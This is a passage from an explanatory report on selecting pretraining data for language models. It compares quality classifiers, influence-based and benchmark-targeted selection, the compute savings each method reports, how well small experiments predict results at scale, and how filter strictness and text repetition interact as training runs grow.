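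Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale and does little to find a small "golden" subset. Another of their experiments supports this. If a score measured general quality, models trained on high-scoring text should predict low-scoring text better than models trained on the low-scoring text itself. That mostly held when the researchers created bad text by shuffling the words of documents, but it did not hold for the classifier's ranking. Among models trained on separate bands of that ranking, those trained on middling text did better than those trained on the top 5 percent or the bottom 30 percent.

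Some of what the classifier learns has nothing to do with quality. The texts in OpenOrca are short, and the classifier trained on them gave shorter documents higher scores. Removing the short examples from OpenOrca did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the web pages used for comparison.

### Selection by effect on a trained model

A more direct approach skips resemblance and estimates what each document does to a model. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, approximate a model's loss on chosen target tasks as a sum, with one term for each training document. A document's term is the change in loss when it is in the training set. The method then has three steps:

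1. Train a few small models, and compute for every document the direction in which it would push their parameters.
2. Use these directions to estimate each document's term for the target tasks.
3. Keep the documents whose terms reduce the loss most.

The researchers selected from the English part of C4, cut into 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens. They chose text to improve performance on three target tasks, which covered reading comprehension, general knowledge and language understanding. On 15 varied benchmarks, most of which the selection had not targeted, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected text matched one trained on random C4 text with twice the computation. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and world knowledge, and the average on other kinds of task did not fall. On the targeted tasks alone, small models matched a larger one trained on random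 text with ten times the computation.

Classifiers based on Wikipedia, books and similar text did no better than random selection in these experiments. Li and colleagues also got poor results when they used these kinds of text as good examples, so this finding doesn't contradict the success of their fastText filter. Many of the selected passages looked useless to a human reader, including a rambling advertisement for sofas.

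Computing a document's effect takes about as much compute as training on it, and Engstrom and colleagues did so with four models of 125 million parameters each. Doing the same for 24 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is about 13 times the compute of Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs, but about 0.01 percent of the estimated compute of the largest pretraining runs. *Influcoder* (2026) calls such scoring prohibitive at the scale of modern datasets and distils it into a small network, but tests it on removing toxic text and tracing facts to their sources.

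Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, also consider when in training a document helps. They treat training as a process they can steer by adjusting the weight on each document. They aim to minimise the loss on target examples summed over all training steps, which favours fast learning as well as a good final model. Their method simulates a stretch of training, then works backwards through it to find, for each step, the parameter change that would most reduce later losses. Documents that push the model in that direction get high scores.

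Scoring a whole corpus directly takes too much computation, so the researchers scored 160,000 passages with a 160-million-parameter model and trained another small model to predict the scores from the text. They then kept 40 percent of a 125-billion-token pool, with some randomness to preserve variety. The target was LIMA, a set of 1,030 high-quality instructions and answers.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the same average accuracy on nine other tasks with half the training computation. Selection used about a ninth as much computation as the full training run, so the net saving for a single model falls from a factor of 2.0 to about 1.6. When the pool was limited to 50 billion tokens, keeping a quarter of it and repeating that quarter four times matched the benefit of having 1.8 times the data. A simpler method that judged documents by their effect on one finished model did slightly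 worse than random selection. The lower loss predicted at the scale of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, is an extrapolation to a model 240 times larger than any trained in the study.

### What a perfect filter could add

We can connect these results to the ceiling if we assume that one token of filtered text is worth m tokens of the pool, whatever the size of the model. The filtered run then needs 1/m as many tokens to reach a given loss. Because C = 6ND, it also needs 1/m of the computation, so the compute multiplier is m.

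DCLM-Baseline's classifier keeps about 16 percent of the tokens that reach it. If the rest were worthless, m would be about 6. The rough conversions from CORE scores put m between 2.5 and 4, which would make a discarded token worth between a tenth and three tenths of a kept one. Much of the discarded text is therefore poor but still useful for training.

Benchmark results suggest that better filters could still add to that factor of 2.5 to 4. If filters only removed noise, the pages that survive a good classifier would be about equally useful, and even a perfect filter would add little. But Li and colleagues' scores rose from 38.7 to 39.8 to 41.0 as they kept 20, 15 and 10 percent of documents, with no sign of levelling off, and Nait Saada and colleagues mostly saw the same pattern. Some of that gain comes from selecting text that suits the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining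 Data Matches Target Tasks* takes this furthest by ranking pages directly by their similarity to test questions. Nait Saada and colleagues note that this method can raise scores on the targeted tests at the cost of generality.

Neither of the methods that estimate a document's effect on a model reported a gain of more than a factor of 2 on general benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that no filter could do much better, because both methods score each document independently. Two pages that explain the same fact equally well get the same high score, even though the second adds little once the model has learned from the first. A perfect filter would account for this. The method in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* goes partway by selecting for quality and variety together. It beat selection by quality scores alone, which had beaten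 FineWeb-Edu.

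## How much compute does better selection save?

The estimate of 2.5 to 4 for DCLM-Baseline's classifier is a rough conversion from a few benchmark scores. Measuring the savings directly requires full learning curves, and so hundreds of training runs. Researchers at Apple did this for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, training more than 500 models on 11 datasets with compute budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Their method of picking pages is called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR.

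On the ten benchmarks it targeted, BETR needed 4.7 times less computation than training on unselected text, and roughly half as much as the best earlier filters. The saving ranged from less than twofold on some benchmarks to more than tenfold on others. On benchmarks it did not target, BETR did worse than DCLM-Baseline's classifier.

### Ranking pages against test questions

Every filter has a target, even if its builders describe it only as "quality". Li and colleagues chose their good examples by benchmark scores. BETR uses the benchmarks themselves as the good examples, in five steps:

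1. The researchers draw 10 million pages from the pool, less than 0.1 percent of it.
2. A neural network turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. It does the same for more than 14,000 benchmark questions, each joined to its answer.
3. Each question ranks the 10 million pages by similarity, and each page keeps the best rank that any question gave it.
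4. The researchers train a fastText classifier to tell the best-ranked tenth of the pages from the rest.
5. The classifier scores the whole pool, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring pages until they have 10 percent of the tokens.

To reach the top tenth, a page must be among the 0.002 percent of pages closest to at least one question, which is about 200 pages out of 10 million. These pages are still only moderately similar to the questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so BETR isn't simply finding copies of the tests.

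Models with about 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens averaged 62.2 percent on the ten benchmarks when each page was scored by its best rank across the questions, compared with 58.2 percent when it was scored by its average relevance to all of them. A page that closely fits one question seems to help more than a page that vaguely resembles many. Replacing fastText with a language model of 302 million parameters lowered the average from 62.2 to 61.6 percent, although the larger classifier sorted the sample pages more accurately. The researchers have no explanation for this.

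As a shortcut, the researchers also trained fastText to distinguish benchmark questions from web pages, then kept the pages that looked most like questions. This method scored 59.7 percent. The classifier separated the two kinds of text with 99.5 percent accuracy, and the researchers suspect that such an easy task teaches it little about which pages are useful.

Leaked test answers can't explain BETR's gain. The researchers targeted only each benchmark's training questions, and they removed from the 24-trillion-token pool passages that overlapped with test questions. With both precautions, the result was 62.3 percent. Targeting the test questions themselves gave 62.4 percent, and skipping the removal gave 62.5. But training questions share their style and subjects with test questions, so the selection is still tuned to the test.

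### Savings from below 2 to above 10

The researchers fitted separate curves for every benchmark and every dataset, because the relationship between predicting the correct answers and choosing them depended on the training text as well as the benchmark. Their compute-optimal models used 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter, about half the usual 20, and data selection did not noticeably change that ratio.

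The table gives multipliers relative to training on the whole pool, for six of the ten benchmarks and for the average score. Each filter kept 10 percent of the tokens. The first three columns of figures are for the 24-trillion-token pool, and the last is for Nemotron-CC.

| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline's classifier | BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | BETR aimed at the ten, Nemotron-CC |
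|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Average score on all ten | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

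On the 24-trillion-token pool, DCLM-Baseline's classifier reduced compute by a factor of 2.6 compared with no selection, which is at the bottom of the range estimated from Li and colleagues' scores. BETR reduced it by a factor of 4.7, a saving of 1.8 times over the classifier. On Nemotron-CC, the classifier saved only a factor of 1.9 over no selection, so BETR's saving over it was larger, at 2.5. Nemotron-CC's own high-quality part saved a factor of 1.7 over no selection, and BETR saved a factor of 2.8 over that part.

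The paper's abstract gives the saving over DCLM-Baseline as 2.1, without a derivation. This is probably an average over the two pools, since 2.1 is the geometric mean of 1.8 and 2.5. The researchers calculated the 4.7 from the curve of the average score. A simple mean of the ten separate multipliers would be 6.5 on the first pool and 5.6 on the second.

Both pools had already been through cleaning rules, so the 4.7 measures only what selection adds after those rules remove the worst pages. Some of BETR's gain on Nemotron-CC may also come from selecting more of that pool's machine-rewritten text, because a model trained only on the rewrites scored 60.6 percent, 5 points more than one trained only on the original pages. The 24-trillion-token pool therefore gives a better measure of selection alone.

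The researchers suggest that the range is wide because selection helps more when only certain pages contain the useful text. The facts needed for ARC-Easy are concentrated in pages such as science explainers, which a filter can find. A model can learn to work out what a pronoun refers to from almost any well-formed text, so selection helps less with that skill.

If each token of selected text were worth a fixed number of ordinary tokens, a filter that keeps 10 percent of the pool could save at most a factor of 10, because about a tenth of a random sample is already text the filter would keep. Some of the ARC-Easy figures are too large to fit this assumption, and BETR's 17.9 is well above the limit. Fitting error may account for part of the excess. The rest would mean that the discarded text hurts performance on this test, perhaps because a small model uses some of its limited capacity learning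 to predict it. A filter's retention rate therefore does not set a firm upper limit on its multiplier for a single benchmark.

### Gains shrink in a longer run

The multipliers are averages over a range of scores, and two of the study's larger experiments suggest that the multipliers fall as scores rise. The researchers trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, then trained the same model on 1.4 trillion. The table shows the average scores on the ten benchmarks.

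| Text from the 24-trillion-token pool | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 56.0% | 63.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 62.3% | 66.5% |

The ranking hardly changed, but the lead that DCLM-Baseline's classifier had over unselected text shrank from 5.0 points to 1.5, and BETR's shrank from 6.3 to 3.2. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the token count, the classifier cuts the tokens needed to score 61.0 percent by a factor of 4.8, but those needed to score 63.3 percent by only 2.5. BETR's saving falls less steeply, from a factor of 7.3 at 62.3 percent to 5.8 at 63.3 percent.

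Unselected text did more than a third of its catching up on MMLU, where the score rose from 27.4 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, to 54.6 percent. Without MMLU, the classifier's lead still falls from 2.7 points to 0.8. The longer run used about 200 tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-optimal ratio, so its results apply more to small models trained for a long time than to large models trained efficiently.

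### Tuning to the test

The researchers also tested BETR with one target benchmark at a time, using the shorter run. Selecting for HellaSwag alone raised its score from 56.1 percent with unselected text to 61.5 percent, but MMLU rose only from 27.4 to 28.7 percent. Selecting for MMLU alone raised its score to 53.0 percent but lowered HellaSwag to 50.8 percent. Selecting for all ten benchmarks together raised both scores, to 48.9 percent on MMLU and 59.9 percent on HellaSwag.

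The same trade-off appears between the ten benchmarks and the 39 others. After the longer run, the model tuned to the ten scored 44.2 percent on the 39, no better than the model trained on unselected text, while BETR aimed at the 39 reached 46.4 percent and DCLM-Baseline's classifier 46.3. On arithmetic and logic problems, the model tuned to the ten scored 20.8 percent, below the unselected model's 22.5. On Nemotron-CC, it beat unselected text by 3.5 points on the 39, but its 48.5 percent was still below the other two methods' 50.6 and 50.4.

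The researchers see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. This also applies to earlier filters, whose builders checked candidate recipes against a similar set of benchmarks. DCLM-Baseline's classifier isn't a neutral baseline here, because Li and colleagues developed it with a test suite that includes most of these benchmarks.

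The more useful experiment for estimating the ceiling selected text for the 39 benchmarks and tested on the ten. It reduced compute by a factor of 3.1 relative to unselected text on the first pool and 3.0 on Nemotron-CC. Relative to DCLM-Baseline's classifier, the factors were about 1.2 and 1.6. These are better estimates of the savings on tasks the filter was not built for, and they are well below 4.7. Despite these overall savings, the selection needed more compute than unselected text on PIQA and HellaSwag, and twice as much on PIQA.

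Targeting many benchmarks was important to this result. The score on the ten did not improve as the researchers went from targeting one of the 39 benchmarks to targeting five, but it rose steadily as they added more.

Carefully written text can be a poor guide to which web pages will help on a given test. When sets of text that people commonly regard as good replaced the benchmarks as the target for selection, the results varied widely. Aiming at code from GitHub gave 52.3 percent on the ten benchmarks and aiming at scientific papers gave 52.6, both worse than the 56.0 with no selection. English Wikipedia gave 55.9. A collection of mathematics questions gave 60.4, about the same as OpenHermes and ELI5 at 60.2 and close to the 60.9 for the 39 benchmarks.

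### Is quality a single scale?

The researchers compared the pages each filter placed in its top tenth and found that filters that picked more of the same pages did not produce more similar models. This counts against the idea, implied by talk of high-quality text, that pages can be ranked on one scale, which filters measure with more or less error.

DCLM-Baseline's classifier and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks had only 32 percent of their top documents in common, yet the resulting models scored within 0.2 points of each other on the ten benchmarks and within 0.1 points on the 39. The two versions of BETR had 47 percent in common, but their models differed by 1.5 points on the ten and 2.2 points on the 39.

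Two filters that each picked a tenth of the pool at random would agree on about a tenth of their choices, so a 32 percent overlap still reflects a shared preference. The rankings were also positively correlated across the whole pool. Plausibly, a single quality scale works at the bottom, where text is too broken to help with any task, but fails near the top, where different kinds of pages help with different tasks. This matches Nait Saada and colleagues' conclusion that filters mainly remove bad text.

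Other comparisons support this. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small language model, compares test models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which test school and exam knowledge, while the DCLM-Baseline models did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday reasoning. A mixture of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM-Baseline nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the knowledge tests and kept much of DCLM-Baseline's strength on the reasoning tests.

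Whether FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu is better depends on the intended use. In perplexity tests reported in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024), models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while models trained on FineWeb were better at predicting ordinary web pages, Reddit threads and other social media.

If equally good filters pick largely different pages, the pool may hold more good text than any one filter keeps. Two selections of 10 percent that share 32 percent of their pages together cover 16.8 percent of the pool. On the 24-trillion-token pool, that would be about 4 trillion tokens instead of the 2.4 trillion in one selection. But the shared pages may hold most of the value, in which case the combined set would be worse than either selection. The SmolLM2 mixture suggests that combining selections does little harm.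 FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline total 5.1 trillion tokens, counting any page in both datasets twice.

### Larger savings reported elsewhere

Several developers report bigger multipliers than the Apple team, and few of those comparisons isolate selection.

Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each of several datasets, keeping everything else the same. On MMLU, FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 percent after 38 billion tokens. The runner-up, the English web portion of the Matrix dataset, needed about 300 billion tokens for a similar score. Because the models are the same size, FineWeb-Edu reached that score with about one-eighth of the computation. However, Matrix came from different crawls and was cleaned differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

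Their results also allow a cleaner comparison with FineWeb, the dataset from which they selected FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on FineWeb reached only 33 percent on MMLU after all 350 billion tokens, so filtering reduced the tokens needed for that score roughly 9-fold. This is close to the 11-fold reduction expected if the discarded text taught nothing relevant to MMLU, since FineWeb-Edu keeps 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens.

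That saving does not carry over to other tests. At the end of training, FineWeb-Edu led FineWeb by 4 points on MMLU and 11 points on ARC, but its average score across all the benchmarks was only about 2 percent higher than that of the best other public dataset. Penedo and colleagues chose their cut-off as a compromise, because a different threshold could raise the knowledge scores but lower scores on tests such as HellaSwag.

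*CoLoR-Filter* (2024) tested explicit targeting in small runs, scoring text by how much better a small model predicts it after extra training on the target tasks. Models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on the selected text matched the accuracy of models trained on random C4 text on eight target tasks, using 11 times less data. On FineWeb, with 680-million-parameter models and 10 billion tokens of training, the method beat FineWeb-Edu's classifier on the same eight tasks at every cut-off. The researchers did not find this surprising, since their filter targeted those tasks and FineWeb-Edu's did not. The factor of 11 is close to the tenfold saving that Engstrom and colleagues found on targeted tasks.

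DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports its own results in *Technical Deep-Dive* (November 2024). It curated RedPajama-V1, an open dataset of web pages, code, scientific papers and books, and trained models with 2.7 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. With five worked examples in each prompt, training on the curated text matched the final average score from the uncurated dataset with 7.7 times less compute. It took 4.6 times less compute to match FineWeb-Edu and 3.4 times less to match DCLM-Baseline. Without worked examples, the savings were 9.1, 3.4 and 2.8 times, respectively.

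These figures don't measure selection alone, because DatologyAI's pipeline also rewrites documents with a language model, changes the proportions of the different sources, and repeats text that resembles the target tasks. Selection can't account for the whole saving unless the discarded text does harm. The company cut a pool of 540 billion tokens to 180 billion, and by the earlier reasoning, keeping a third of the text should otherwise save at most a factor of about 3. DatologyAI also trained its filters on reference text that it knew to be close to its evaluation tasks. It says that it limited the repetition and checked for leaked test questions. No outside group has reproduced these figures, and DatologyAI, as a vendor, has an interest in reporting large ones.

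Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, compared with 66 percent for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the two performed similarly on an average of 53 language tasks. Meta trained 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula the DCLM model used 6.6 times less computation.

Data selection is not the only difference between the two training runs. Meta also trained Llama 3 8B on code and other languages, which English tests don't measure. The model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and at that point further training raises scores very slowly. A ratio of training budgets measured there overstates the saving, because Llama might have reached almost the same score with much less training.

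| Comparison | Reported saving | Tests | Same model and training? | Same starting text? | Selection only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETR over the cleaned 24-trillion-token pool | 4.7 | Ten it aimed at | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BETR, aimed at other tests, over the same pool | 3.1 | Ten it did not aim at | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BETR over DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 1.8 | Ten it aimed at | Yes | Yes | Yes |
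| FineWeb-Edu over FineWeb | About 9 | MMLU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FineWeb-Edu over Matrix | About 8 | MMLU | Yes | No | No |
| DatologyAI over RedPajama-V1 | 7.7 | Average of 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DatologyAI over DCLM-Baseline | 3.4 | Average of 15 | Yes | No | No |
| DCLM 7B model over Llama 3 8B | 6.6 | Average of 53 | No | No | No |

The rows with "yes" in all three columns are like-for-like comparisons. Among them, only FineWeb-Edu's factor of about 9 is much larger than 5, and it is for a single benchmark that suits educational text. Averaged over a broad set of benchmarks, the like-for-like compute saving from selection over cleaned web text is a factor of about 3 if the filter was not aimed at the tests and nearly 5 if it was.

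### How far can small experiments be trusted?

All the like-for-like figures come from models far smaller than commercial ones. Developers also choose datasets by training small models on each candidate and assuming that the best dataset at that size will be best at full size. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and variants with stricter or looser filters. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 1,050 models.

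They measure decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs in which the corpus that gives the better model at 1 billion parameters also gives the better model at a smaller size. Guessing would be right half the time. Comparisons between models with 150 million parameters were right about 80 percent of the time, judged by the average of ten benchmarks. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 of those decisions were wrong.

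That accuracy is good for the amount of compute used. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter run takes about 1/44 of the compute of a billion-parameter run. But decision accuracy counts all pairs of corpora equally, including pairs in which one corpus is obviously worse. A developer choosing between two strong filters has a closer comparison to make, and the error rate there is probably higher than one in five.

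The reliability of small models also depended on the benchmark. They predicted the winners on ARC-Easy and MMLU with very little computation, but HellaSwag took much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the full-size runs gave a useful signal. Small models therefore rank datasets most reliably on the same knowledge tests where selection saves the most compute. A team that relies on these tests may choose a filter that works very well for ARC-Easy but no better than average on other benchmarks.

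Magnusson and colleagues improved some of the predictions by measuring the probability a small model gives to the right answer instead of counting how often it picks that answer. Probability changes smoothly, so it shows progress even in a model too weak to answer correctly. This raised decision accuracy from near chance to 80 percent on two programming tests but did not help on two common mathematics tests.

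Fitting scaling laws to several small models did no better than ranking datasets at one size, even though a fitted curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow and a ranking at one size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues take the 80 percent as a sign that overtaking is relatively uncommon between those sizes, but they note that the observed curves cross frequently. They cannot easily tell real crossings from noise, because scores for the same corpus varied between otherwise identical billion-parameter runs, with standard deviations of up to 2 points.

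The test also covered only a 44-fold increase in computation, and its largest runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 700,000 times less than the estimate for the largest pretraining runs. An 80 percent success rate over that range is weak evidence about a 700,000-fold increase. Mohri and colleagues have already seen the raw pool go from worst to best as models grew.

We also can't tell from a correct ranking of filters how much compute they will save. In the Apple experiments, BETR still beat the other filters with ten times the tokens, but its lead over unselected text halved. The best filter strictness also changed with the size of the run, so a filter tuned in small experiments may keep too little text for a large one.

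## Why does the best filter loosen as training runs grow?

A strict filter leaves better text but less of it. For a small training run, a developer can train on just the best few percent of the pool. A larger run uses up that text, so the developer must repeat it or let in worse pages. Large models also seem to learn more from mediocre pages than small ones do, so the best filter can loosen even before the good text runs out.

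### The trade between quality and quantity

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measurement of this trade in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Language models rarely train for more than three or four epochs, but CLIP models often train for 30 to 40, so they run short of good data much sooner.

The pool held 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. Some models trained on all of it, and others on the tenth that an existing CLIP model scored as the best matches, a filter similar to the one behind the widely used LAION dataset. After 128 million training samples, the models trained on filtered data were 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 image tasks. Their lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million samples the models trained on the whole pool were more accurate. By then, the filtered runs had used each pair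 about 35 times, and the unfiltered runs three or four times.

The best filtering strictness also changed with the length of the run. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent of pairs worked best and keeping 40 percent worked worst. At 640 million samples, the order reversed.

To predict these reversals, the researchers started from a standard learning curve, in which the error after n samples is

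y = a × n^b + d

Here b is negative, and it is more negative for better data. They assumed that b moves towards zero each time the model sees the same data, halving after a fixed number of repeats. In their fits, the best tenth of the pool started at −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth at −0.10. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth was less useful than the third-best tenth was the first time the model saw it.

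Fits to the separate tenths predicted which combination would work best on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, without any training on combinations. The predicted best choice was the top tenth for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top fifth for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent for longer ones. Test runs on the combinations matched these predictions well.

The numbers don't apply to language models. A CLIP model compares every image with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that larger pools might delay the reversal, and they don't know whether their fitted constants would hold for a pool 100 times larger. Their general point that the right filter depends on the training budget does apply to text.

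### The best share to keep in a single pass

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, from Apple, tested this with BETR, its benchmark-targeted filter. It ranked the tokens of Nemotron-CC and trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent. No run repeated any text, so a shortage of text could not explain any loosening.

The top 3 percent gave the best scores below about 10²¹ FLOP, the top 10 percent around 10²², and the top 30 percent from about 10²³. The researchers fitted the best share as

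F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in FLOP. Under this formula, the best share doubles whenever compute grows 16-fold. It gives 4 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and 22 percent at 10²³.

The formula reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the estimated compute of the largest pretraining runs. Taken literally, the formula implies that a developer with that budget should train on all of Nemotron-CC without a quality filter.

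The formula may not hold that far. The largest runs behind it used 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so even the 30 percent at 10²³ is a prediction from fitted curves, and 4 × 10²⁵ is 6,500 times the largest run. The researchers didn't test any share between 30 and 100 percent. They chose a power law because it was simple and fitted well, and they note that another shape might fit better as the share approaches 100 percent.

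The result also depends on the pool. On the cleaned 24-trillion-token pool from DCLM, the best share rose more slowly:

F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14

This gives 10 percent at 10²³ FLOP and doesn't reach 100 percent until about 10³⁰. Rounding the exponent to two decimals could move that last figure by a factor of ten either way. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of the largest runs, the formula for one pool implies keeping everything, while the other implies keeping a third.

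Both formulas assume that the model grows along with the budget. When the researchers held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened the training, the best share of Nemotron-CC grew with the number of training tokens D:

F = 0.26 × D^0.13

That is 10 percent at 1.4 trillion tokens and 13 percent at 15 trillion. A developer who trains a small model for a long time should therefore filter more strictly than one who uses the same compute to train a larger model.

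But the formulas ignore scarcity, which pushes toward a looser filter. The top 3 percent of Nemotron-CC is only about 190 billion tokens, and the entire pool has 6.3 trillion. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need more than 8 trillion tokens at the 10 to 12 tokens per parameter that the researchers found optimal. A developer would have to loosen the filter or repeat text before reaching that budget, whatever the fitted curve implies.

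### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated the value of repeated text in language models. They express a repeated dataset as a number of effective tokens, meaning the fresh tokens that would be worth as much:

D′ = U × [1 + 15.5 × (1 − e^(−R/15.5))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes over them after the first, so four epochs means R = 3. The constant 15.5 comes from fitting many training runs. D′ then replaces D in the scaling law.

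Four epochs on the same text are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and ten are worth 7.8. After 40 epochs, another repeated token is worth only about 8 percent of a fresh one, and repetition can never make a dataset worth more than 16.5 times its size in fresh text.

The same work applies a similar discount to model size, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.5. Once a model exceeds the compute-optimal size for the distinct tokens, extra parameters help less and less.

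We can use the token formula to see when a strict filter stops helping. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of the pool and each kept token is worth m average tokens from the pool. A developer trains a model of fixed size for the same number of steps on either the whole pool or the filtered tenth. The table shows how large m must be for the filtered text to produce the better model.

| Passes over the whole pool | Passes over the filtered tenth | Smallest m at which the filter wins |
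|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 |

A filter with m = 2.6, the saving measured for DCLM-Baseline's classifier on the cleaned pool, would therefore stay ahead until training reached the equivalent of just over four passes over the pool. After that, a weaker but looser filter would beat it. The calculation favours strict filters because it leaves out the discount for oversized models. It also assumes that good and bad text lose value at the same rate, whereas Goyal and colleagues argue that a count of effective samples cannot describe a mixture of the two.

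### Ten passes over strictly filtered text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the first row of that table in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline text with one epoch of text that had passed only the RefinedWeb rules. Both runs used the same number of training tokens, so the DCLM-Baseline run had a tenth as many distinct tokens.

The outcome depended on a training setting called weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages the model from memorising its training text. With higher weight decay, ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb at every compute budget tested. The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

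Repetition still hurt performance. The table shows the 12.6-billion-parameter model's average score on the 22 CORE tasks, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Every run used 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

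With the usual weight decay, ten epochs did 0.061 worse than one epoch of fresh text. Doubling the weight decay cut the gap to 0.027. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of repeats, although at ten epochs doubling it worked better than tripling it.

The formulas from Muennighoff and colleagues help explain why the comparison was close enough to depend on this setting. The 25 billion distinct tokens suit a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, a tenth of the actual size. After both discounts, the run is equivalent to training a model of about 6.7 billion parameters on 197 billion fresh tokens, which takes 2.4 times less compute than the developer used. This loss nearly cancels the 2.6-fold saving from the classifier.

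Repetition did less harm when models had more training tokens per parameter, and more harm when a larger model was trained on the same number of tokens. Better datasets did not withstand repetition better. Repeated training on C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline reached diminishing returns in a similar way, as measured by how well models predicted text from C4.

Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, heavily repeating DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered dataset, would do worse than repeating RefinedWeb text a couple of times. This agrees with the lower rows of the break-even table.

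### Repeating some pages more than others

A developer can repeat some pages more than others instead of choosing one cut-off and repeating everything above it equally. Fang and colleagues also varied how many times each page appeared when they trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

When all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline were available, the best method was to use each of the highest-ranked pages once. This gave a CORE score of 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random sample. The ranking used each page's classifier score and its number of near-copies in the dataset, since pages with many copies tended to be better.

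They then made text scarce by cutting the dataset to 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates. Using every page equally often gave 40.4, and so did using only the best pages and repeating them five times. The best result, 41.2, came from repeating the top pages up to five times and weaker pages fewer times. The differences are small, but they suggest that a developer short of text should include weaker pages but use them less often than good ones.

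The DCLM-Baseline filter produced a dataset with 33 percent near-duplicates from one sample of Common Crawl and 83 percent from a sample 20 times larger. Distinct good text therefore grows much more slowly than the crawl, so a strict filter runs out of it sooner than its token count suggests.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues trained models for as long as further training helped. On their 670-million-token sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions.

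This happened sooner with larger models. At 1 billion parameters, training on raw text gave a loss of 3.37, the lowest of any dataset, and larger models would probably have lowered it further.

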